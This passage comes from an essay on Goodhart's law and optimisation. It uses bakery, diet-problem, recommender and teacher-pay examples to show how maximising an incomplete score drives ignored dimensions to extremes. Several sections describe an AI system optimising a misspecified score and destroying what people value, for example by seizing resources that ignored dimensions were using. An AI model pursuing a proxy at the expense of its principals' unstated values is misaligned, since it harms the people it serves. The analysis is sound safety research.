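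The score's correlations with people's other concerns are likely to be well above 0.01, however, because those concerns are not random weighted sums. A manager chooses output as the score because it matters to the firm, and the things that matter to a firm are often connected.

### Stronger methods of search

A similar limit applies to methods other than best-of-n selection. Mroueh shows that if a score's tail is no heavier than a bell curve's, any method with a divergence of D nats can raise the score's average by at most √(2D) standard deviations. The same inequality applies to w, so the squared shifts of independent bell-curve dimensions, measured in standard deviations, add up to at most 2D.

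For the 10 nats in OpenAI's experiments, the limit allows a shift of 4.5 standard deviations in one dimension or 0.14 in each of 1,000. A guided search can reach a far larger divergence. The text that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the language model, so a method that always outputs it has a divergence of about 1,340 nats. That would allow a shift of up to 52 standard deviations in one bell-curve dimension, or 1.6 in each of 1,000, though their search didn't necessarily produce shifts of that size.

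Best-of-n selection can still be a good model of reinforcement learning with a limit on its divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) compares the two for text in which each step depends on the one before and the score is a sum over neighbouring steps. If both methods have the same divergence limit per step, the difference per step between their output distributions shrinks to zero as the text gets longer.

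Exact optimisation has no such budget, because it doesn't draw from the base distribution at all.

### When many small shifts add up

Dilution offers little protection if people care about the total. Suppose each of 1,000 independent dimensions records the pollution from one of a factory's chimneys, and selection raises each by 0.19 standard deviations. No chimney looks unusual, but the total rises by 1,000 × 0.19 = 190. Since the total's standard deviation is only √1,000, or about 32, total pollution is now 6 standard deviations above average. This is within the budget, which limits w, because w here is the total divided by its standard deviation.

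Correlated dimensions can even become extreme individually. Suppose the 1,000 ignored dimensions are different signs of haste in a factory, such as near misses, skipped inspections and tired workers, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If the score rises and falls with their average, perhaps because rushed factories produce more, its correlation with each of them is about 0.71. Choosing the best of a billion plans then raises each dimension by about 4.3 standard deviations on average. About 960 of the 1,000 dimensions end up more than three standard deviations from their means, compared with 2.7 in a random plan. The squared shifts add up to more than 18,000, about 500 times the maximum for independent dimensions.

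The budget therefore depends on how many separate ways the options vary, and a long list of features may reflect only a few such ways. If one underlying factor affects a thousand things people care about, selecting with a score that favours this factor changes them all together.

### Uncorrelated but far from safe

A correlation of zero does not show that a dimension is safe either. Suppose a bakery scores loaves by the darkness of their crust, s, which follows a standard bell curve. It ignores how badly baked they are, which grows with the square of the distance from the usual darkness:

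u = s² − 1

Loaves can be badly baked because they are pale and doughy or because they are dark and burnt. These effects cancel out, so the correlation between darkness (s) and how badly a loaf is baked (u) is exactly zero, even though u depends entirely on s. If the bakery picks the darkest of a billion loaves, s is about 6 and u is about 35. The standard deviation of u is √2, so the chosen loaf is about 25 standard deviations worse baked than average.

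This can happen without a heavy tail. The chance that u exceeds a large value falls roughly as e^(−u/2), so its tail is light, although heavier than a bell curve's. For tails of this kind, Mroueh gives a looser limit, which grows in proportion to the divergence instead of its square root. For a billion draws, the limit on the rise in u is about 34 standard deviations.

The example is also consistent with the factor-n limit. About two in a billion random loaves have s above 6 or below −6, so a search through a billion loaves may well find one. The low probability of such a loaf is not a measure of how burnt it is.

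The same is true of harm in general. A disastrous plan with a very high score can be so rare that it barely affects the average harm, but a long enough search will probably pick it.

### Extremal Goodhart

The burnt loaf is an example of what *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls *extremal Goodhart*. When a proxy takes an extreme value, conditions may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed how the proxy relates to their goal. The paper distinguishes this from *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the goal improves less than the proxy does.

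Extremal Goodhart comes in two forms. In *model insufficiency*, people rely on a simplified relationship that is roughly right for ordinary options, but selection picks options where the omitted terms matter. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself differs for extreme options. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer relate to wind damage in the usual way.

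Model insufficiency can make selection harmful even if the proxy has an excellent correlation with the goal. Suppose the bakery's customers like a dark crust but dislike badly baked bread, so that the true value of a loaf is

V = s − 0.2 · (s² − 1)

Across ordinary loaves, darkness has a correlation of 0.96 with true value, and the average true value is 0. The darkest of 100 loaves has an average true value of 1.4. That average falls to 0.3 for the darkest of a million and −1.1 for the darkest of a billion, at which point the bakery would do better to pick a loaf at random. Selection does harm here, even though all the tails are light, because the score's error depends on the score. In the earlier model, where the score was true value plus an independent error, selection could become useless but never harmful.

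Garrabrant has remarked that extremal Goodhart disappears in simple cases such as correlated dimensions of a multivariate normal distribution. In such a distribution, the relationship between the dimensions is the same at the extremes as elsewhere. If a score s and a true value V are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r, then options with a given score have an average true value of r·s and a variance of 1 − r². *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations* (2012) also uses this standard result. The average changes linearly with the score, and the variance is the same at a score of 6 as at a score of 0. As long as r is positive, more selection always raises the average true value. If darkness and true value were jointly normal, with the same correlation and spreads as in the bakery, the darkest of a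 billion loaves would have an average true value of 6.1 instead of −1.1.

The calculations for jointly normal dimensions therefore assume away one of the main ways in which selection could do harm. A correlation coefficient doesn't show whether real relationships stay straight far beyond the range of ordinary options. In the bakery's case, a plot of true value against darkness for a thousand loaves would reveal the curve. A curve one tenth as strong would be much harder to see, but true value would then keep rising until the score reached 25. The probability that a random loaf scores that high is below 10⁻¹³⁷, so best-of-n selection would never reach the point where more darkness does harm. Exact optimisation would pass that point if the ovens could get hot enough.

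Limits on what is feasible can have the same effect as a curve. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the score and the true value are correlated bell curves, but no option can lie outside a circle around the average. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5, options with a score of 3 have an average true value of 2.4, and those with a score of 4 average 2.6. Above a score of 4.9, no option can have a true value above 1, and the only option with a score of 5 has a true value of 0. Finding an option above 4.9 takes tens of trillions of draws, whereas exact optimisation selects the option with a score of 5 directly. At that extreme, the correlation among ordinary options no longer matters, and the shape of the feasible set determines which option wins.

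## Linear scores and corner solutions

Exact optimisation is easiest to analyse in a *linear program*, where the score and every constraint are linear. Each constraint, such as a spending limit or a minimum output, cuts the space of options along a flat surface, so the feasible set has flat sides. If the set is bounded, at least one of its corners has the highest possible score. This result doesn't involve a probability distribution, so it holds whether tails are heavy or light.

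### The corner theorem

To see why, take a best option that is not a corner. It lies on a line between two other feasible options. A linear score changes at a constant rate along that line, so if it changed at all, it would be higher in one direction and the option would not be the best. The score must therefore be constant along the line, and we can slide the option along it until it hits another side of the feasible set. If it is still not at a corner, we can slide it again within that side. Each slide brings the option up against at least one more constraint, so it eventually reaches a corner with the same score.

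Queen Mary University of London's *Solutions of Linear Programs* gives a formal proof and a small example. The score in the example is x₁ + x₂. Neither variable can be negative, x₁ + 2x₂ can be at most 6, and x₁ − x₂ can be at most 3. The feasible set has four corners, (0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0) and (4, 1), with scores of 0, 3, 3 and 5. The corner (4, 1) is therefore the best of all feasible options, including the infinitely many that are not corners.

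Corners also tend to contain many zeros. If m equations link the variables and no variable can be negative, a corner has at most m non-zero variables. If an option had more than m, we could change them slightly in some combination that still satisfied every equation, and the opposite changes would work too. The option would lie halfway between the two resulting options, so it would not be a corner.

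An inequality becomes an equation if we add a variable for its *slack*, the distance between the option and the limit. These slack variables count towards the maximum of m non-zero variables at a corner. A corner therefore has at most as many non-zero ordinary variables as *binding* constraints, meaning constraints with no slack.

Heinz Bauer proved a more general theorem in 1958, which covers *convex* scores. A score is convex if a mixture of two options never scores higher than the same mixture of their scores, as with increasing returns. The feasible set can have curved sides, but it must be closed and bounded and contain every mixture of its points. The measure of how badly a loaf is baked, s² − 1, is convex, so over any range of darkness it is highest at one of the two ends.

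### The cheapest diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler used prices for 77 foods to look for the cheapest diet that would give a person enough of nine nutrients (counting calories as one) for a year. No direct method of solving such problems existed, so he worked partly by trial and error and found a diet costing $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. Two years later, nine clerks with desk calculators found the exact solution, which cost $39.69, in about 120 working days.

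Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* solves the problem again by computer, using 1939 prices, and finds that the cheapest diet contains five foods and costs $39.66.

| Food | Cost per year | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dried navy beans | $22.28 | 171 kg |
| Enriched wheat flour | $10.77 | 136 kg |
| Cabbage | $4.09 | 50 kg |
| Spinach | $1.83 | 10 kg |
| Beef liver | $0.69 | 1.2 kg |

The diet contains five foods, and the other 72 are at zero. With nine constraints, the corner theorem guarantees at least 68 zeros. The diet has four more because only five constraints bind: calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C are exactly at their minimums.

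The other four nutrients exceed their minimums, iron by the most, at 60 milligrams a day against a minimum of 12. Neither the score nor any constraint penalises extra iron, and 48 of the 60 milligrams come from the beans, which are in the diet because they are a cheap source of other things. The same kind of coupling produces molecular smiley faces, though this case is much milder. The extra iron could still matter for health, since *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2025) gives 45 milligrams as the upper limit for an adult woman.

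The most obvious unscored dimension is palatability. Dieticians of the time drew up low-cost diets that were two or three times as expensive as Stigler's, and he attributed the difference to the dieticians' attention to taste, variety, prestige and custom. He knew his own calculation left these out, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone".

The exact solution takes very little search. With one slack variable for each nutrient, the problem has 86 variables and nine equations, so there are about 460 billion ways to choose which nine variables may be non-zero. Google's program took 14 steps and about a millisecond. It moves from one corner to a better one, as the *simplex method* does, and skips nearly all the possibilities. The simplex method takes exponentially many steps on some contrived problems, but it is usually fast. The bounded-search objection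 is therefore weak for linear problems of this kind.

### Dantzig's vinegar

George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method in 1947, later used it to plan his own meals. He told the story in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, so he limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and looked for the diet that would make him feel fullest, measured by the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. He entered data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 at the RAND Corporation and asked his wife, Anne, to cook whatever diet it produced.

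The first diet was a little odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons (about 1,900 litres) of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as containing no water, so every litre counted as filling. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit the broth out.

He then asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor answered that no limit was needed, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the bouillon cubes at three a day. The next diet included two pounds of bran a day, and after he capped the bran, two pounds of molasses took its place. Anne then took over the planning, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

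The vinegar and the bouillon cubes illustrate different problems. A false entry in the data made the score for vinegar wrong. The score for bouillon may have measured dry weight correctly, but it ignored salt. People had not needed to write down a limit on salt before diets were chosen by exact optimisation, because ordinary diets stay far below 200 cubes a day.

Each repair also removed one extreme food and let in another, much as Yudkowsky's limit on moving heavy material led the machine to build other machines. But enough repairs together can make the diet less extreme. Wallingford and Masters find the cheapest diet from a list of 60 foods sold in Boston in 2023, subject to a calorie requirement and 21 lower and 16 upper limits on nutrients. The diet has 11 foods for a woman, with 11 binding constraints, and 8 foods for a man, with 8 binding constraints. They say that early diet problems,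 which often had only a few lower limits, produced diets of a few foods in extreme quantities, and that adding upper limits makes diets more varied and palatable.

*Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), from the operations research society INFORMS, describes an update of Stigler's problem with 1998 prices. The resulting diets contained 12 foods, including milk, bananas and peanut butter, but still exceeded the upper limit for manganese. INFORMS adds that such calculations are no good as literal menus for people but very useful for mixing feed for chickens and cattle. A plausible reason is that cost and nutrients cover most of what a farmer wants from feed.

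### Four feasible sets

Corners do not by themselves make ignored dimensions extreme, and they don't have to contain zeros. The textbook example *Optimized Diet* has three foods and three requirements, and the cheapest side dish uses all three foods: 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber.

The effect of selection on the ignored dimensions depends on the shape of the feasible set. In the table, the score is x₁ alone, and the maximum x₁ in each set is 10.

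| Feasible set | Constraints | The other dimensions when x₁ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Every dimension is between 0 and 10 | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| Ball | The squares of all dimensions add up to at most 100 | Exactly 0, the centre of their range |
| Budget | No dimension is negative, and all of them add up to at most 10 | 0, their minimum |
| Inputs | Every dimension is between 0 and 10, and x₁ can't exceed any of the others | 10, their maximum |

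In the box, x₁ is unrelated to the other dimensions, just as a factory's output is unrelated to the colour of its roof. Some corners have the top score, but so do options with moderate values on all the other dimensions.

In the ball, moving away from the centre on any other dimension lowers the maximum possible x₁. The best option therefore has every ignored dimension exactly in the middle, the opposite of what Russell describes. It is still a corner in the strict sense, because no point on a ball's surface is a weighted average of other points in the ball.

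The budget is the case that fits Russell's sentence and the story of Midas. Anything spent on safety or comfort leaves less for x₁, so the exact optimum puts nothing into them. A general theorem about scarce resources extends this to many other scores and constraints. The fourth set has the opposite effect. If output requires machines, staff and electricity, maximising output pushes all three to their limits. This is good if the score ignores the number of well-maintained machines, but bad if it ignores the amount of coal the factory burns.

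These results hold for two dimensions or a thousand. The number of dimensions affects only how the best option compares with a random one. In a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 10, a random option is typically about 0.3 from the centre on each dimension. Maximising x₁ puts the ignored dimensions exactly at the centre, so they are less extreme than in a random option. If we draw options evenly from the 1,000-dimensional budget set, each dimension averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Maximising x₁ sets each ignored dimension to zero, which is its lower limit but only one standard deviation below average. The damage is clearer in the total of the 999 ignored dimensions, which falls from about 10 to zero.

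### When many options tie

In the box, every option with x₁ = 10 has the same score, so the algorithm determines whether the other 999 variables take extreme or moderate values. The simplex method always returns a corner, where each of them is at 0 or 10. If it starts with every variable at 0, it raises x₁ to 10 and stops, leaving the rest at 0. *Interior-point methods*, which approach the answer through the inside of the feasible set, return the centre of the tied options, where the other variables are all at 5.

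Large ties are common in some practical problems. In *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, Rothberg (2025) tested PDHG, a newer method that runs well on graphics processors and favours neither the centre nor the corners, on 63 large linear programs with such ties. In each problem, PDHG's solution left at least 100,000 variables away from their limits, and at least twice as many as a corner would allow.

To reach a corner, Rothberg fixed the variables that determined the score and gave the rest random weights between 0 and 1. Optimising the arbitrary second score defined by these weights moved the solutions close to corners. In the 54 problems where the method finished within an hour, the number of steps still needed to move variables to their limits fell, on average, to 0.5 per cent of its earlier value.

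Users of such software often prefer corner solutions. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) calls them the gold standard, partly because they put most variables at their limits and are easy to write down and update. Programs that use interior-point methods therefore usually add a step called *crossover*, which converts a central solution into a corner, and users rarely turn it off. So an ignored variable can end up at a limit because of a software convention, even if nothing in the problem requires it.

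### Accidental weights

Even a tiny weight can break an exact tie. Suppose the score for the box is x₁ + 0.001·x₂, where the second term is accidental, perhaps from a rounding error or a weak correlation in the data. The best option now has x₂ = 10, or x₂ = 0 if the weight is −0.001, even though moving x₂ across its entire range changes the score by only 0.01, a thousandth of what x₁ contributes.

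Best-of-n selection is usually much less sensitive to small weights than exact optimisation. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, choosing the best of a billion candidates by the same score moves x₂ by about 0.006 standard deviations on average. Doubling the weight on x₂ doubles the shift. With exact optimisation over the box, a weight of 0.001 has the same effect on x₂ as a weight of 1,000.

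Sampling many candidates can also magnify the effect of a small weight if the scored dimension reaches its limit. If we draw 100 candidates evenly from the box, the best one has an average x₂ of 5.1, close to the average of 5 for a random candidate. If we draw a billion, about a million have x₁ within 0.01 of its limit, so x₂ largely determines which of them wins, and the winner's x₂ averages 9.99.

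This is less of a problem for sampling when there are many dimensions. If all 999 other dimensions have accidental weights of 0.001, some positive and some negative, the best of a billion candidates moves each only about half a unit away from 5, because the effect of the search is spread across all of them. Exact optimisation still sends each of them to a limit. This happens even if nobody cares about these dimensions or knows that they are in the score.

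The Boston diets respond to prices in a similar way. When Wallingford and Masters doubled the price of fat-free milk from 30 to 60 cents a serving, whole milk replaced it in the woman's diet. The cost of the diet rose from $2.88 to $2.89 a day. The two diets were almost equally cheap, so a small difference in cost was enough to change which foods appeared.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses the same instability in reinforcement learning. The score there is a reward, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A small change in the reward can change the value of each action only slightly. For example, if a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much, changing every reward by at most 0.001 changes the value of any action by at most 0.01, assuming the best choices afterwards. But when two actions are nearly equal in value, even a tiny change in reward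 can switch the best policy from one to the other.

Xu considers near-ties common in language models, because many different texts can answer a question correctly. If the reward covers only the final answer, whatever breaks the tie determines the format, length and reasoning. Near-ties can also be useful, since a small bonus for correct formatting may be enough to change the model's behaviour.

Xu also proves that small changes in reward lead to small changes in policy if the score includes a bonus for *entropy*, meaning randomness in the choice of action. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.001. Exact optimisation always picks the better one. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the agent picks it 50.25 per cent of the time. This makes the policy more stable, but the agent often picks the slightly worse action.

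### Curved objectives

One objection is that few real objectives are linear. The eighth of *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design* is that in nature "the optimum is almost always in the middle somewhere", and that engineers should distrust claims that it is at an extreme. Cook points out that linear programming implies the opposite. He reconciles the two by noting that many things are roughly linear over a useful range but not at the extremes, where curvature pulls the optimum back from the edge. An optimum at the edge may therefore mean that the model is unrealistic there.

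A reader's comment under Cook's post quotes Richard Feynman's advice to choose gears from the middle of the catalogue. Gears at one end have so many teeth that they are hard to make, and those at the other end have so few that they break easily. Another reader suspects a selection effect, because problems with their optimum at the edge often have obvious answers, so people don't think of them as optimisation problems.

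Curvature in the score can help if it applies to the dimension at risk. Suppose the accidental score for the box, x₁ + 0.001·x₂, also includes a penalty of 0.005·(x₂ − 5)² for unusual values of x₂. The best x₂ is then 5.1 instead of 10, and doubling the accidental weight moves it only to 5.2. But the penalty has to be strong enough. If it is a hundred times weaker, the best x₂ is still 10.

When a fixed budget is divided, diminishing returns prevent a near-tie from producing an all-or-nothing choice, but they do little for a dimension whose weight is far too low. Suppose a town splits 10 million dollars between schools and hospitals, with A million going to schools and B million to hospitals. With the score A + 1.001·B, hospitals get everything. With √A + 1.001·√B, hospitals get 5.005 million and schools get 4.995 million, because the first dollars spent on either raise the score more than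 the last. But with √A + 0.001·√B, hospitals get about ten dollars. If the score leaves out hospitals, schools get everything with or without the square root, since the amount that maximises √A also maximises A.

*When Goodharting is optimal*, a post that contrasts linear with diminishing returns, argues that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is optimal for the stated rewards. On this view, people fear the result because they implicitly know something about the rewards that they left out. This can be knowledge of diminishing returns. For example, a town's residents may want both schools and hospitals because each additional one of either adds less value, but a linear score omits that reason.

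Curvature in true value alone gives no protection, as the bakery's burnt loaf shows. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with a curved feasible set. People value happiness x and beauty y equally, so true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, so each further unit of either uses up more of that limit than the last. True value is highest at about (3.32, 3.32), where it is 6.64. A score that includes only happiness leads to (4.25, 0), where true value is 4.25. For someone who starts at (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25. Someone who starts at (2, 2) gains slightly, because they lose only 2 units of beauty, which can't fall below zero, and gain about 2.25 units of happiness.

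## Scarce resources and trade-offs the score does not see

Under a fixed budget, whatever one dimension uses is unavailable to the others. In the linear example with a budget, exact optimisation left the ignored dimensions with nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the same happens with curved scores and curved limits. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah connects their result to Russell's claim and adds that an AI system will take any resources a forgotten dimension was using and apply them elsewhere.

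### A model without probabilities

In this model, people care about L dimensions of the world, and true value rises whenever any of them rises. Things people dislike therefore have to enter as their opposites, for example clean air instead of pollution.

An option is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit. Cost rises with every dimension, and each dimension has a lower bound. The score depends on only J of the L dimensions and rises with each of those. Value, cost and score are all continuous, so a small enough change in an option changes them only slightly.

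An AI system then changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible set, until the score approaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make no assumption about the route it takes.

Nothing in the model is random. It has no base distribution and no measurement error, so its conclusions can't depend on heavy tails.

### Why ignored dimensions fall to their minimum

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on an option, every unscored dimension is at its lower bound there. To prove it, suppose the system has settled on an option where an unscored dimension, such as comfort, is above its lower bound.

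1. Reduce comfort slightly. The score stays the same, because it doesn't depend on comfort.
2. The cost is now lower, because cost rises with every dimension.
3. Use the saving to increase a scored dimension. Since cost is continuous, some small increase fits within the limit.
4. The score is now higher than before, so the original option did not have the highest score.

The trade in this proof can be as small as we like, so the argument also covers a system that makes only small improvements and stops when it can't find another. Such a system may miss the highest score, but it won't stop while an unscored dimension is above its minimum. In this model, a system can therefore push ignored dimensions to their limits without searching through strange and distant options.

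The proof doesn't use true value, so, as Neth points out, it also covers scores that people chose only because of a correlation. Suppose people want x but use y as the score because the two have been correlated in the past. If x and y compete for the same resource, maximising y drives x to its minimum, however strong the correlation had been.

### A recommender system with four dimensions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers score only revenue and engagement. (Squares rise only for numbers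 above zero, so the theorem applies if zero is the lowest possible value for each dimension.)

The best option sets all four dimensions to 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the score instead sets revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and the other two to 0, for a total of 14.1.

Suppose the service starts with revenue at 2, engagement at 4, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a true value of 18. Optimising the score can raise true value at first and lower it later. The table shows the highest possible true value at each score, which the service reaches by dividing its remaining capacity equally between the two ignored dimensions.

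| Score, as a share of its maximum | Each scored dimension | Each ignored dimension | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| 99% | 7.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| 100% | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Most of the loss in true value comes at the very end. Raising the score from 99 to 100 per cent of its maximum adds 0.14 to the score but lowers true value by 1.9 units. A system that stopped at 90 per cent could still leave the designers better off than they were at the start.

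With L dimensions instead of four, the best total is 10√L. Maximising the sum of only J of them gives a total of 10√J, so √(J/L) of the true value remains.

| Scored dimensions | Dimensions people care about | Share of the best true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 71% |
| 1 | 10 | 32% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3% |

In this model, the loss grows with the number of ignored dimensions, because each one loses everything it had and the losses add up. By contrast, when best-of-n selection acts on independent dimensions, a fixed budget of shifts is spread more thinly as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 dimensions and one of them scored, the optimised option is worth 10, the same as spreading just 1 per cent of the capacity evenly over all 100 dimensions. Almost any reasonably balanced starting point would therefore be better than the optimised option.

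The square root arises because the limit applies to the sum of squares, so it is not a general law. If the limit applies to the sum of fourth powers instead, scoring two of the four dimensions preserves only 59 per cent of the best value. If it applies to the plain sum, nothing is lost, because every way of dividing the budget gives the same total. The loss depends on how quickly returns diminish as more of the resource goes to the same dimension.

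### When the loss has no limit

The recommender can't do worse than a true value of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe in their second theorem when the damage can grow without limit.

The condition concerns the set of options that are within the cost limit and reach at least a given level of true value, ignoring the lower bounds for now. For every level, this set must be *compact*, which here means that it contains its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to options that either exceed the cost limit or fall below the given level.

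They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete score is dangerous, meaning that optimising it eventually brings true value down to or below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an unscored dimension is low enough.

Neth's example with happiness and beauty, where the score counts only happiness, satisfies the condition. The result depends on how low beauty can go:

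| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the optimum | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.07, but a system that scores happiness alone will still do it.

Another of Neth's examples violates the condition. In it, x + y can be at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the score is y. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to people. Maximizing the score therefore pushes x to its minimum, which is what people would want. The first theorem applies in both examples, so it shows that ignored dimensions become extreme, but not that the result is bad.

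Diminishing returns are what usually separates the two cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a dimension as the true value gained per unit of extra cost. They prove that the compactness condition holds if three things are true:

- Each dimension's sensitivity never rises as the dimension grows, and eventually approaches zero.
- Each dimension contributes separately to value and to cost.
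- An extra unit of any dimension always costs at least some fixed amount.

Diminishing returns in true value make neglecting a dimension more harmful, because the last units of a scored dimension are worth much less to people than the first units of an ignored one.

### Neth's better conditions

One of Neth's two objections to the compactness condition is that it doesn't guarantee harm, because the lower bounds may not be low enough. The condition holds in the example with happiness and beauty, but when beauty can't fall below zero, someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains from optimisation.

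The condition also excludes any true value that has a lower bound. Suppose we squeeze the sum of happiness and beauty into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The options keep the same ranking, and someone who starts at (3, 3) still ends up worse off. But every option is now worth more than 0, so the set of options above that level extends forever and the condition fails. It would be odd if the danger of a bad score depended on whether there is a limit to how bad things can get.

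Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* holds if every option with the highest true value has at least one unscored dimension above its minimum. The highest-scoring option then can't have the highest true value, because all its unscored dimensions are at their minimums. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some unscored dimension is above its minimum at the starting point and every feasible option with that dimension at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Optimisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

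From (3, 3), Actual Balance holds, since no option without beauty is worth more than 4.25. From (2, 2), only Minimal Balance holds.

Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for harm. In the recommender example, an option with no diversity can be worth 17.3 if the other three dimensions share the capacity, so Actual Balance holds only if the starting point is worth more than 17.3. But selecting on a score that covers only two dimensions does harm from any starting point worth more than 14.1, because it removes well-being as well as diversity.

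Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem shows that every ignored dimension goes to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. The condition is still useful because people can judge whether it is true in a particular case. A university department that maximises its number of publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat balanced, so there is some reason for the way things are.

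Under these conditions, we can also calculate how much value is lost by using a bad score. In the example, the best option is worth 6.64 and the optimised one 4.25, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units of value to measure beauty and include it in the score.

All these results concern the end point. How quickly true value falls, and whether it rises first, depends on the route the system takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, without further assumptions, a system might destroy a large amount of an ignored dimension for a tiny gain in the score, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. If the system wastes nothing and the score covers the dimensions with the highest sensitivity, true value rises at first.

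### Removing the trade-off

If the harm comes from the system taking a shared resource, preventing that should help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that must leave every unscored dimension as it found it. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6. The system would then get its highest score by raising revenue from 2 to 3.7 and lowering engagement from 4 to 3.7. True value would rise from 18 to 19.5 instead of falling to 14.1.

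They also consider a case where people replace the score at regular intervals. If each new score covers the most and the least sensitive dimensions, and the system holds the others constant, the process converges to the best option. Neth objects that people would eventually have to measure every dimension and its effect on true value. People who could do that would have little need for an incomplete score.

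A score can include every dimension and still lead to a bad result if it weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant run by an AI agent that cares about both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget for ingredients, the agent may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

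Cross and colleagues consider the options where no dimension can rise without another falling. If people find any of these options terrible, some score that rises with every dimension will lead the system to choose it. They stress that they have shown only that such scores exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

In the recommender example, moderate errors in the weights do little damage, so a rough weight for a dimension is much better than none. If the score gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of diversity and well-being, when all four should count equally, the result is still worth 19.0 out of 20. Giving revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others reduces it to 10.3.

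### Teachers and builders

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are measurable. One example was the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

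Suppose a school can measure basic skills perfectly but can't measure higher-order thinking at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, per unit of effort on basic skills, then becomes

bonus = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder further effort on one task becomes for the teacher as effort on the other increases, and C₂₂ measures how much harder further higher-order teaching becomes as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much higher-order teaching each extra hour of basic skills displaces.

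If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable and an extra hour of one displaces half an hour of the other, the bonus should be half what it would be for unrelated tasks. If it displaces a full hour, there should be no bonus. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative, and the bonus should be higher than for unrelated tasks. Economists call the tasks *substitutes* in the first two cases and *complements* in the last.

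Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that all tasks draw on a single pool of attention. A builder is willing to work some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for careful work. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives the builder a reason to put all of those hours into speed. Tiny accidental weights have the same all-or-nothing effect in linear problems. If careless work makes the job worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward punctuality.

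Whether real tasks compete in this way is an empirical question. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report a randomised trial in 300 rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. In 200 of the schools, teachers could earn bonuses, averaging about 3 per cent of a year's salary, for their students' progress in mathematics and language. After two years, students in those schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than students in the other 100. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus.

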